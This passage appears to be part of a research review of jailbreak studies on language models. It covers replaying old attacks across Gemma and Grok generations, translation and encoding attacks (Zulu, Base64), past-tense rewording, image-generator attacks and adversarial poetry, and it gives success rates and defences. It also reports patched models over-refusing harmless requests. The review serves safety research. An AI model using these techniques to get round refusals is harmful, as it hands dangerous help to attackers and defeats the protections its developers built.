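### The count that changed the Gemma study's conclusion

In the first version of the study, Mitra counted every answer that was not a refusal as a success. By that count, 49% to 52% of the replayed attacks worked on Gemma 1 and 44% to 46% on Gemma 3, but only 14% to 18% on Gemma 4. Attacks seemed to carry over easily between generations until Gemma 4. The drop looked like good evidence that Google had made Gemma 4 safer against attacks in general, including ones it had not been trained to resist.

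Most of those answers were harmless, so the count had the same flaw as the keyword judge that Nguyen and colleagues tested. When Mitra counted only answers with harmful content, the success rates on each attack's own target fell to between a third and a half of their earlier values, and the replay rates fell to between a sixth and a sixteenth. The order of the generations stayed the same. But since almost nothing carried over to any generation, Mitra now treats the low rate on Gemma 4 as weaker evidence of general safety gains.

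The revised version also withdrew a claim of statistical significance. Mitra had compared generations with a permutation test, which asks how often a random division of the runs into two groups would separate them as clearly as the real one. With three runs for each of two models, there are

6! / (3! × 3!) = 20

possible divisions. The real division and its mirror image are equally extreme, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/20 = 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The first version had reported values of about 0.03 because of a programming error. Gemma 3's weakness appeared in every run and also with plain requests, so it is probably real, but three runs can't establish it by this test.

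The new count depends more heavily on the judge's harm labels, which are less reliable than its refusal labels. Mitra had a larger Llama model check 52 high-scoring answers. The two judges agreed on 96.2% of the refusal labels, but the larger model confirmed only 34 of the 46 answers that the smaller one had labelled harmful. For copyright, it confirmed 5 of 10. When only a few per cent of replayed attacks appear to succeed, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in twenty could account for most of those successes.

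### Carry-over between Grok versions

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *REPRO*, built an automated attacker that rewrites prompts until a judge rates the answer as harmful. In their experience, attacks found on xAI's Grok 2 often worked on Grok 3 and Grok 4.1 with minimal changes. They conclude that updates fix particular attacks but not the weaknesses shared by the whole model family.

They did not measure how often this happened, and it is hard to tell from the published results because the attacker can reuse earlier successes for up to eight of the 24 prompts in its opening batch. In their query records, the opening batch was enough for all 20 requests on a small Grok 3 model. The old attacks may have carried over, or the model may have been easy to jailbreak with new ones. The judge was also least reliable on Grok 4.1, where it and two other judges all agreed on only 61% of a sample of 33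 answers, compared with 80% across all the models they checked.

The Gemma and Grok findings may be compatible. Mitra sent each old attack once, without changes, whereas Alotaibi and Ahmed allowed changes and many attempts. If each old attack had an independent 5% chance of working on a new model, an attacker with 24 of them would have about a 71% chance that at least one worked. Rewriting the attacks that failed would improve the odds further. An attacker with a large collection can therefore make good use of old attacks even when the low success rate of each one looks reassuring.

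### Other ways a retest can mislead

Researchers can be sure which model they tested if they used a dated snapshot or downloaded weights. An alias leaves this uncertain, and results can shift even when no new version has been announced. Chu and colleagues saw small fluctuations on GPT-3.5 after the February switch and suspect that OpenAI kept updating the model. If researchers record only the model's public name, nobody can later tell whether two results came from the same model.

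A new filter outside the model can also look like an improvement in the model itself. Chu and colleagues tested Prompt-Guard, a small model that screens prompts. It cut the success rate of the public role-play prompts to almost zero but left TAP at 59% and DrAttack, which splits a question into innocent-looking fragments, at 55%. GPT-3.5 showed a similar pattern in February 2024, when the role-play prompts failed and TAP still worked. Chu and colleagues credit better safety alignment in the model, but a new filter could have had much the same effect. However, Prompt-Guard also stopped GPTFuzz, whose success rate stayed fairly stable on GPT-3.5.

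The choice of questions affects a jailbreak's measured success rate even when the prompt and the snapshot stay the same. On the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4, AIM succeeded on 62% of Chu and colleagues' questions but 31% of Chen, Zaharia and Zou's. Chu and colleagues included topics such as political campaigning, on which models often answer without any jailbreak, and they used a different judge. Anyone who treated the two figures as before-and-after measurements would wrongly conclude that the model had changed a lot.

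Another weakness of public test sets is that developers can train on them, either deliberately or by accident when collecting text from the web. HarmBench appeared in 2024, before Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, so its requests could have been in either model's training data. A model trained to refuse those 400 requests might still answer similar ones. There is no sign that such training helped Gemma 3, which did worse than its predecessors on the plain requests. Testing Gemma 4 on new requests that Google could not have seen would show whether its improvement extends beyond HarmBench.

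## Harmful requests in other languages and encodings

In 2023 several research groups found that translated or encoded harmful requests got past the refusals of leading chat models. A developer can recognise a DAN prompt by its wording because many people paste the same text, but a harmful request translated into Zulu has no invented character or stock phrases. Anyone can make one with a free translation tool.

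### Twelve languages on GPT-4

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful English requests from AdvBench, a public test set, into 12 languages. They sent the translations to the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4, translated the answers back into English and labelled them by hand. They counted an answer as a success if it engaged with the request, and as unclear if it was nonsense or missed the point. They grouped the languages by resources, meaning roughly how much data exists in each.

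| Language | Resources | Success | Refusal | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, untranslated | High | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Italian | High | 0.6% | 99.2% | 0.2% |
| Mandarin | High | 2.7% | 96.0% | 1.4% |
| Arabic | High | 3.7% | 93.9% | 2.5% |
| Hindi | High | 6.5% | 91.9% | 1.5% |
| Ukrainian | Middle | 2.3% | 96.0% | 1.7% |
| Hebrew | Middle | 7.1% | 91.9% | 1.0% |
| Thai | Middle | 10.4% | 86.0% | 3.7% |
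| Bengali | Middle | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% |
| Guarani | Low | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |
| Hmong | Low | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Scottish Gaelic | Low | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Zulu | Low | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |

An attacker who tried all four low-resource languages got a harmful answer to 79.0% of the requests. The combined rate was 21.9% for the mid-resource languages and 11.0% for the four translated high-resource languages. The 79.0% rate is high in large part because the attacker had four attempts at each request. If success in each low-resource language were independent of the others, the combined rate would have been about 84%.

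GPT-4 refused requests in Hmong less often than requests in the other languages, but it often only named the language or translated the request into English. Hmong was less useful to an attacker than Zulu mainly because GPT-4 was worse at it. Even the successful answers were less detailed than those produced with AIM, a role-play prompt. Some answers were unclear because GPT-4 misread the request, for example by taking a request for a hacking script to be about a theatre play.

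### Mismatched generalization

Yong and colleagues explain these results with an idea from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). Pretraining covers a wide variety of text, so a model learns to read Zulu and also Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters, digits and symbols. Refusal training uses far fewer examples, and few of them are in languages like Zulu or encodings like Base64. The model therefore answers harmful requests in forms of text where it has learned to follow instructions but not to refuse. Wei and colleagues call this mismatched generalization and distinguish it from competing objectives, in which a prompt such as DAN sets the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse.

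They tested the idea in spring 2023 on 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. When they encoded the requests in Base64 and asked for answers in Base64 too, GPT-4 complied with 34% of them and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 with 38%, compared with 3% and 0% in plain English. GPT-3.5 complied with only 3% of the encoded requests, but 91% of its answers were unclear because, like Vicuna in Chu and colleagues' tests, it mostly couldn't decode Base64.

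Encoding the request but not the answer worked much less often, 9% of the time on GPT-4 and never on Claude. Wei and colleagues infer that how a model begins its answer influences whether it goes on to refuse. An answer in Base64 presumably doesn't begin with the usual apology.

Whether other encodings worked depended on what the model could read. With ROT13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, GPT-4 complied with 16% of the requests and gave unclear answers to 62%. *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* (2023) reports a comparison of models, including Claude 2 and Llama 2, in which Claude 2 could converse in ASCII codes but none of the models could converse in a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places.

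Claude v1.3 is another example of how a patch for one attack family may do little against another. It resisted every role-play prompt in the test and refused even a harmless question inside one, much as GPT-3.5 later refused to add 1 and 1. Wei and colleagues take this as a sign that Anthropic had trained it against harmful role-play. But when they combined Base64 with an instruction to begin cheerfully and a ban on the usual words of refusal, Claude complied with 66% of the requests. Without Base64, the instruction alone had worked on none of the requests and the ban alone on 16%. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) proposes that such combinations may work because of mismatched generalization, in which a model may resist each technique separately but the mixture lies too far from its training examples.

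Wei and colleagues conclude that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a small filter that can't read Base64 can't flag a harmful request written in it. Base64 is easy to handle because ordinary software can decode it exactly before the filter reads it. Zulu is harder because the filter needs to know Zulu or have a good translator.

OpenAI may have patched the Base64 prompt soon afterwards. Yong and colleagues tried it on the June snapshot of GPT-4 and it succeeded on 1 of 520 requests, which they suggest was due to a new safeguard. But Chu and colleagues later got answers to more of their questions in Base64 than in plain English on the same snapshot, which would be unlikely if the model had learned to refuse requests more readily when they were in Base64. If there was a patch, it may have blocked little beyond the wording that Wei and colleagues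 had disclosed to OpenAI.

### Fine-tuning on translated refusals

Speakers of Bengali or Swahili can also get harmful answers without trying to jailbreak a model. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers both this unintentional case and deliberate attacks. For the paper's test set, MultiJail, native speakers translated 315 harmful requests into nine languages. GPT-4 labeled the answers after they were machine-translated into English, and in a pilot its labels agreed closely with those of human evaluators.

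ChatGPT (the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5) gave unsafe answers to 0.6% of the English requests, 4.3% of those in high-resource languages and 14.9% of those in low-resource languages. For GPT-4, the figures were 1.0%, 3.6% and 10.2%. These rates are far below Yong and colleagues' results for Zulu. The two studies' GPT-4 results nearly matched for Bengali (about 13%) and Arabic (between 3% and 4%), but differed for Thai (10.4% in Yong and colleagues' test and 5.1% in Deng and colleagues'). Deng and colleagues didn't test Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Hmong or Guarani.

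In the deliberate attack, the English text of AIM came before each translated request. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 80.9% of these requests and GPT-4 to 40.7%, compared with 72.1% and 28.3% when the request was also in English. Translating AIM as well weakened the attack, lowering ChatGPT's rate to 58.7%. The drop was largest in the low-resource languages, probably because ChatGPT could no longer fully interpret the role-play instructions.

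Deng and colleagues then tried to close the gap with a method they call Self-Defence. ChatGPT wrote its own training data, using a few English examples to produce 50 requests with suitable answers. Of these, 30% were harmful requests paired with refusals, and the rest were ordinary. ChatGPT translated the pairs into the nine languages, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the resulting 500 pairs. The share of unsafe answers to the translated requests fell from 10.2% to 4.0%, and from 80.9% to 60.0% when AIM was added.

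They varied the share of harmful requests in the training data to measure how much usefulness the model lost. Usefulness in the table is the average accuracy on two multilingual reasoning tests.

| Harmful requests in the training data | Safe answers, no jailbreak | Safe answers, with AIM | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82.3% | 37.0% | 46.7% |
| 30% | 93.0% | 34.0% | 41.4% |
| 70% | 95.3% | 69.0% | 40.8% |
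| 100% | 97.7% | 83.7% | 35.3% |

The model became much safer when trained only on refusals, but it lost about a quarter of its accuracy. It scored 23.3% on one of the two tests, worse than guessing among that test's three answers, so it may have started to refuse or evade ordinary questions. Deng and colleagues suspect that the training refusals were too brief and should have explained more. Each test used only 30 questions per language.

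The table also shows that, against AIM, the model trained on 30% harmful requests did no better than the one trained on none. Before any fine-tuning, ChatGPT had answered safely only about 18% of the time on the full set of translated requests with AIM. Much of the gain against AIM may have come from fine-tuning itself, regardless of what the examples taught.

Self-Defence covered every language in the test, so its results can't show whether refusals in Swahili would also help in Zulu. Results from SeaLLM-v2, an open model tuned for Southeast Asian languages, give some reason to doubt that they would. The model gave unsafe answers to 2.9% of the requests in Vietnamese, 4.4% in Thai and 6.0% in Javanese, all languages it was tuned on, but to 26.0% in Bengali and 30.5% in Swahili.

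### When training in English carries over

There is also evidence that safety training can carry over to other languages without translated data. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained several open models to prefer the non-toxic text in each of 24,576 English pairs. They then gave the models the openings of toxic texts in 17 languages and sampled 25 continuations of each. For mGPT, a small multilingual model, the chance that at least one continuation was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. The proportional drop was smaller for Llama 3, from 64.2% to 20.1%, perhaps because the researchers adjusted less than 2% of that model's weights.

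Researchers found 36 neurons in mGPT that promoted toxic words and responded to toxic prompts in many languages. Training in English made these neurons less active in all of those languages. Manually reducing the neurons' activity, without any training, cut the average toxicity score from 0.175 to 0.032.

The fall in toxicity was largest for languages such as Spanish, Italian and Dutch, and smallest for Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, on which mGPT had trained least. Li and colleagues could partly predict the size of the fall from how closely a language matched English inside the model. They measured this match by how often a sentence's internal representation was enough to identify its English translation, and it had a correlation of 0.73 with the fall in toxicity.

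These results conflict with those of Yong and colleagues less than they seem to. Li and colleagues tested only high- and middle-resource languages, and in Yong and colleagues' tests GPT-4 also refused most harmful requests in such languages. The tasks differ too, because a model can learn to avoid the words that make a continuation toxic, but it has to recognise the purpose of a harmful request, which may consist of ordinary words. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which training to refuse malicious requests carried over poorly to other languages.

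Refusals are therefore most likely to transfer when the model represents a sentence in the other language much as it represents the English one. Translating a harmful request works best as a jailbreak in languages that the model knows well enough to follow the request but represents too differently from English for the refusal to transfer. Zulu seems to have been such a language for GPT-4 in 2023. The model often couldn't follow requests in Hmong, and it refused them in Italian.

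In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) looked for this pattern inside three small open models by training simple classifiers on the models' internal activations to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The classifiers worked well for Hindi, Swahili, Turkish and Indonesian, even under conditions where the models often failed to refuse. The activations evidently differed between harmful and harmless requests, but not in a form that triggered the refusal the models had learned in English. For Yoruba and Zulu, the classifiers did little better than chance in the models' later layers, so the difference had faded by that point.

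### Retests on newer models

By 2026 much of the gap between languages had closed, at least for the languages in MultiJail. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) ran that test set on 13 newer models. On average, 24.5% of answers in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese were unsafe, compared with 22.2% in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese. The gap was 2.3 percentage points, whereas Deng and colleagues' figures give 10.6 points for ChatGPT and 6.6 for GPT-4.

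| Model | Unsafe rate in low-resource languages minus rate in high-resource languages |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | +17.4 points |
| EXAONE 3.5 (7.8B) | +9.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.8 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | +0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.3 |
| o4-mini | −0.5 |
| Llama 4 | −1.1 |
| Qwen 3, Kimi K2 | −1.5 each |

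Lee and colleagues state that all frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are within one point, but their figure for Gemini 3 Pro is 2.8. Small models from 2024 have the two largest gaps.

A model with a small gap between languages can still be unsafe, since it may answer harmful requests equally often in all of them. The average of 22.2% in the high-resource languages is still high. As with HarmBench, developers could also have trained on MultiJail, which has been public since 2023. MultiJail leaves out the four languages that worked best against GPT-4 that year, including Zulu and Hmong, so the retest provides no evidence about them. It is good evidence that developers have caught up on Bengali and Swahili.

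In their main experiment, Lee and colleagues compared 1,235 harmful requests in English with Korean versions prepared by professional translators. Most of the requests were inside jailbreak wrappers such as role-play. Across 14 models, the answers in Korean scored about 10 points lower on a 100-point scale of harm. When the researchers asked directly, without the wrappers, closed models were still slightly safer in Korean, but open models were less safe in Korean than in English. Part of the apparent safety in Korean thus came from wrappers that worked less well after translation, as AIM did on ChatGPT.

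### Mixed languages and changed alphabets

A developer that covers Hindi in its usual script may still miss Hindi in Latin letters, which many people use when typing. Ifebi and colleagues tested such variants on small versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Aya Expanse, using 385 requests from AdvBench in 18 languages. They translated each request in full, translated the result into English and back again, or respelled the translation in another alphabet. The table gives the share of requests that the model did not refuse.

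| Form of the request | Hindi, Llama 3.1 | Korean, Aya Expanse |
|---|---|---|
| Full translation | 15% | 14% |
| Extra round of translation | 48% | 51% |
| Translation in Latin letters | 99% | 98% |

They also made mixed-language requests by translating only the words that distinguished a harmful request from its harmless counterpart. With those words in Zulu and the rest in English, Llama 3.1 failed to refuse 85% of the requests and Aya Expanse 62%. Mixing was no more effective than full translation on Llama, which failed to refuse 97% of the requests written entirely in Zulu. It may have been more effective on Aya, which failed to refuse only about 35% of requests fully translated into the five lowest-resource languages, but another of the study's summary figures for Aya is much higher.

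The study counted every coherent answer that was not a refusal as a success, so it may overstate the effect when its results suggest that a change of alphabet removes almost all the protection. Chu and colleagues, who checked whether answers were harmful, measured 21% for Zulu on a small Llama 3.1, not 97%. An answer that only translates the request into English, which Nguyen and colleagues often got from one small model, would pass the coherence check. A model that can't understand Hindi in Latin letters won't refuse the request, but it won't give useful help either.

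The results are also odd for languages that already use Latin letters. Rewriting Scottish Gaelic in Latin letters should change almost nothing, yet the rate on Qwen fell from 90% for the full translation to zero for the rewritten version. Something other than the alphabet must have affected that result.

The only evidence for a larger model is one case from Lee and colleagues, in which Mistral Large 3 responded cautiously when a request named Korean criminal groups in Korean script, but not when the same names appeared in Latin letters. They chose the case as an illustration and didn't measure how often this happens.

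## Harmful requests put in the past tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found that leading models often answered harmful requests put in the past tense. These requests ought to be easier to recognise than translated ones, since they stay in English and keep the same topic and most of the same words. Translation can get a harmful request past a model because refusal training contains little text in most languages. In the restaurant example, a chatbot that won't reveal how the kitchen makes the sauce explains in detail how the kitchen used to make it.

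### Ten models and twenty attempts

Andriushchenko and Flammarion took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set that covers ten categories of harm. GPT-3.5 rewrote each request as a question about the past, in up to 20 slightly different wordings. The rewritten questions contained no role-play or instructions on how to answer. A request counted as a success if any version of it got a harmful answer.

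The ASRs in the table are based on judgments by GPT-4, the main judge, except in the column for the stricter judge. The stricter judge was a large Llama 3 model that required specific harmful detail.

| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Past tense, stricter judge | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0% | 27% | 9% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 74% | 47% | 25% |
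| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0% | 74% | 51% | 59% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 50% | 56% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 6% | 82% | 41% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 66% | 42% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 50% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 56% | 94% |

A third judge, which applied fixed rules, was less reliable. It counted 34% of the direct requests to GPT-4o mini as successes, while the two language-model judges counted 1%. But the past tense raised the success rate on every model under all three judges, so only the size of the effect depends on the judge.

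Llama 3 did best, but it was also the only well-known model that Andriushchenko and Flammarion ran with a system prompt stressing safety. R2D2, an open research model, did worst. Its makers had trained it to resist GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of odd characters to append to a request. That training evidently gave little protection against an ordinary question about the past, although R2D2 also answered direct requests more often than any other model.

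### The requests that GPT-4o kept refusing

The attack success rate on GPT-4o rose from 1% for direct requests to 88% for past-tense requests, partly because the past-tense attack was allowed 20 attempts. With a single past-tense attempt, the rate was 57%, which is a fairer comparison with the 1% for a direct request.

If each attempt at each request had an independent 57% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be

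1 − (1 − 0.57)^5 ≈ 98.5%

If every request had the same chance of success on each attempt, the chance of a request failing all 20 attempts would be about one in 20 million, and GPT-4o should have answered all 100 requests. It answered 88, and for many of the models the success rate began to level off after about ten attempts, so the requests must have differed in difficulty. If 12 of them had no chance of success, the other 88 succeeded about 65% of the time on the first attempt, and almost all of them would succeed within 20 attempts.

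More attempts might have produced answers to some of the remaining 12. GPT-4o answered each of 50 requests from AdvBench, the older test set that Yong and colleagues translated, within 100 attempts. Those requests may also have been easier.

For most models, rephrasing requests in the past tense worked almost every time when they were about hacking, fraud, economic harm or government decisions. It worked less well for harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests in these categories contain more conspicuous words, which are enough to trigger a refusal in any tense. The attack was also less effective on very specific requests, such as one for a poem glorifying a particular event, because a question about how people used to write such poems invites a description of them rather than the poem itself.

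### Why the future tense worked less well

Questions about the future worked less often than questions about the past on every model, though usually still far more often than direct requests. The largest relative drop was on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the success rate was 53% for the past tense and 5% for the future tense.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion offer two hypotheses. Refusal training may include more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events than about past ones. Or models may treat questions about the past as harmless history and questions about the future as possible plans.

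The o1 models, which reason before they answer, provide some support for the idea that models treat questions about the past as harmless. In successful attacks, summaries of the model's reasoning often show that it recognized the request might be harmful but answered because the question was historical. The answers tended to be less useful to an attacker than the 78% and 84% success rates suggest. Some gave general advice on writing an article when the original request was for the article itself.

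OpenAI had also placed input filters in front of the o1 models. These blocked 78% of the direct requests on average but only 27% of the past-tense ones. The weakness therefore extended beyond the main model's refusal training, although the filters' training data could have had a similar gap. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not test the training-data hypothesis directly, which would require counting how many of the developers' refusal examples use each tense.

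They suspect that refusals carry over better between languages than between tenses because a model represents the same idea similarly in English and Italian, but has to represent past and present differently to tell them apart. They did not measure these representations. The contrast with translation is also less clear than they imply, since GPT-4's refusals had not carried over to Zulu.

### Old suffixes on a newer model

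Andriushchenko and Flammarion also reused suffixes that GCG had found on Vicuna. According to the stricter judge, these suffixes succeeded on 47% of the requests to GPT-3.5, the same rate as past-tense rewording. On GPT-4o, the suffixes succeeded on 1% of the requests and past-tense rewording on 65%.

"Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?" concludes that newer models can patch known attacks and remain vulnerable to new ones. An attacker who had relied on GCG suffixes could switch to rewording requests in the past tense, which is simpler and needs no search. The suffixes worked less well on GPT-4o than on GPT-3.5, but this is weaker evidence that OpenAI had patched the whole GCG family, because the suffixes were made for Vicuna and may have suited GPT-4o less well. Rerunning the search on GPT-4o or a closer substitute would be a better test.

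### Training a model to refuse past-tense requests

Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tried to patch the weakness. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train the January 2024 snapshot of GPT-3.5 on 394 past-tense questions made from 50 of the requests. They paired each question with the same one-sentence refusal and kept the other 50 requests for testing.

The training data included ordinary conversations so that the model would not learn to refuse too often. All four versions of the data had the same number of refusals, so a larger share of refusals means fewer ordinary conversations. The conversation counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

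| Share of refusals in the training data | Ordinary conversations | Past-tense ASR | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no extra training | None | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | About 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | About 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | About 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | About 900 | 0% | 61% |

Over-refusal here is the share of harmless requests that the model refused, out of 100 on the same topics as the harmful ones. The original model's ASR of 74% appears to be based on all 100 harmful requests, and the other rates on the 50 test requests.

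With 2% refusals, the attack still worked on 12 of the 50 test requests (24%), while the model refused only three more of the harmless requests than before. This was a good trade-off compared with Llama 3, which did worse on both measures, with an attack success rate of 27% and an over-refusal rate of 19%.

Raising the share to 5% stopped the 12 attacks that still worked, but it also made the model refuse another 16 of the 100 harmless requests. At 10%, one test request got through again, probably by chance, and the model refused almost a third of the harmless requests. At 30%, it refused most of them. A model that refuses this much will block past-tense attacks whether or not it has learned anything about tense.

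The patch also worked on requests that were not in its training data. But GPT-3.5 had produced the training and test questions in the same way, so they were probably very similar. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the patched models only on direct and past-tense requests. They did not try the future tense, translation or role-play, or let an attacker adapt to the patch, so the experiment gives no evidence that the patch would stop other rewordings of the same requests.

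They also did not measure how the patch affects harmless questions about history, which the model seems most likely to refuse by mistake. A student who asks how medieval armies made gunpowder is using the past-tense form that the model has learned to refuse. Nor did they check whether the model became worse at other tasks, as ChatGPT did when Deng and colleagues trained it on translated refusals.

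Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect that more training data would improve the balance between blocking attacks and refusing harmless requests. They also mention checking the model's answers, which seems easier than anticipating every possible question.

### The past tense on models from late 2025

Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 with 60 new requests based on risks in Nigeria, including local fraud schemes, homemade guns and election interference. They wrote each request in English and Hausa, in the present, past and future tenses and in a fourth version that combined past and future. The table gives the ASR for the English requests.

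| Model | Present | Past | Future |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 38% | 83% | 37% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73% | 92% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 85% | 43% |

Across both languages, the average was 60.0% in the present tense, 84.4% in the past and 42.8% in the future. Changing the tense therefore still made a large difference more than a year after Andriushchenko and Flammarion published their results.

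The rates don't show that models had become easier to jailbreak since 2024. Some of the requests were mild, such as how to cheat in an exam, and the models often answered them without any rewording. The study also used a different judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and scored one answer to each version of a request. It would take a rerun with the original 100 requests to tell whether developers had reduced the weakness for more serious harms.

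The judge probably made too few errors to explain the gap between tenses. It agreed with human experts on 86.7% of 270 answers, missed harmful content in 9.6% and wrongly reported it in 3.7%. But this comparison doesn't show whether the errors were equally common in every tense.

Unlike in 2024, the future tense made a harmful answer less likely than a direct request did. Said and Sani think models are more cautious about speculation. The future-tense questions may also have been less useful to an attacker, because a model can only guess how people will commit fraud in ten years, and a guess is less likely to contain working instructions.

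### Past-tense requests for images

*A Simple Adaptive Past-Tense Attack for Jailbreaking Multimodal* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) applies the method to three image generators: OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, Google's Gemini Nano Banana Pro and the open model Stable Diffusion XL. The attack, PAST2HARM, starts with a past-tense version of a request from JailbreakBench. If the generator refuses, GPT-3.5 adds more historical detail, such as a period or a reference to old documents. If the generator complies, the attack asks for something more extreme.

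| ASR within eight steps | Past tense only | PAST2HARM | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 71% | 88% | 40% |
| Gemini Nano Banana Pro | 57% | 69% | 30% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 41% | 56% | 20% |

The tenses rank in the same order as in the results for text, but the exact rates are doubtful. The paper's summary gives success rates of 100%, 83% and 67% for PAST2HARM, well above those in its full results. The rates for individual categories of harm, weighted by the number of requests in each, also average three to five points below the overall rates.

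The only figure for requests without rewording is 31%, on Stable Diffusion XL, so there is no way to tell how much the past tense helped on the two commercial systems. It is also unclear why the past tense helped so much on Stable Diffusion XL, since Mukhopadhyay reports that this model's main safeguard is a filter that checks the finished image, not the prompt.

Grammar and historical detail both seem to have contributed. On Stable Diffusion XL, changing the verbs by a fixed rule raised the attack success rate from 31% to 62%, and having GPT-3.5 rewrite the requests with historical detail raised it to 88%. When the requests asked for increasingly extreme images, their severity peaked at the sixth step and then declined. One request for a campaign mocking overweight people eventually produced images promoting self-acceptance. Mukhopadhyay did not test any defence.

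### Harmful requests in verse

A developer that fully patched past-tense jailbreaks would still have to deal with other changes of style. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) put harmful requests into verse and tested them on 25 models from nine developers. They sent each poem once, with no follow-up.

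Bisconti and colleagues first used 20 handwritten poems in English and Italian about weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control over AI systems. Each poem described its subject through metaphor and ended with an explicit instruction. On average, 62% of the answers were harmful. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a harmful answer to all 20 poems, GPT-5 to two and GPT-5 nano, a smaller version, to none. They give no success rate for the same 20 requests in prose, so this part of the study can't show how much the verse contributed.

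The larger part of the study makes that comparison. Bisconti and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, to convert 1,200 harmful requests from a public safety benchmark into verse, with five of the handwritten poems as style examples. They then tested both the original requests and the verse versions.

| Developer | ASR in prose | ASR in verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
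| Mistral AI | 21.9% | 70.7% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Qwen | 6.3% | 62.2% |
| Moonshot AI | 6.1% | 52.2% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |
| All 25 models | 8.1% | 43.1% |

Verse raised the average success rate in all 12 of the benchmark's harm categories, so the technique is universal in the sense that it works across many kinds of request, but it does not work on every model. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmful answers to 0.6% of requests written in verse, compared with 2.3% of those in prose, and GPT-5 did so for only 6.1% of requests in verse. Within the GPT-5 family, the smaller models resisted better, perhaps because they could not understand the request in the poem.

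Three open models judged the answers by majority vote, and all three were also among the 25 models under test. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, also wrote poems for the test. People labelled 600 of the answers, and Bisconti and colleagues report strong agreement with the judges. They regard their rates of unsafe answers as a lower bound, but they count compliant engagement with a harmful request as unsafe, which could include answers of little use to an attacker. They applied the same rules to prose and verse, so the large difference between the two rates is more reliable than either rate alone.

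Newer Anthropic models have also resisted most attempts at another kind of single rewording, which adds persuasive arguments to the request. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports success rates of 3.0% on Claude Opus 4.8, 0.4% on Fable 5 and 7.6% on Fable 5.1. The increase from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 may be a regression, although the overall rates do not all come from the same set of attempts. The study counted an attempt as successful only if four of five judges found the answer harmful. Measured success rates for this attack depend heavily on the judge. On three small open models, Nguyen and colleagues measured an average success rate of 52.7% with one judge and 6.7% with another.

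### What makes verse effective

*From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) attributes the success of harmful requests in verse mainly to mismatched generalization, which is also how Wei and colleagues explained the success of requests encoded in Base64. Models can understand a request in verse, but their refusal training consists mostly of prose. Andriushchenko and Flammarion explain the success of past-tense requests in the same way.

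Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026), in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, looked for the feature of verse that matters most. They used Qwen3-14B, an open model that gave harmful answers to 10.4% of requests in prose and 46.9% in verse. For each poetic device, they took 30 pairs of poems and prose requests, removed the device from the poems and added it to the prose.

No single device explained the effect. Removing rhyme made 5 of 30 successful poems fail, and adding it to prose made 7 of 30 refused requests succeed. But in those seven cases, rhyme mattered only because it had forced the researchers to replace typical harmful words with synonyms. When they moved the harmful words from the prose into the poems, the outcomes changed accordingly. Refusal in this model seems to depend heavily on familiar vocabulary. This fits Andriushchenko and Flammarion's finding that the past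 tense worked least well on topics with conspicuous words.

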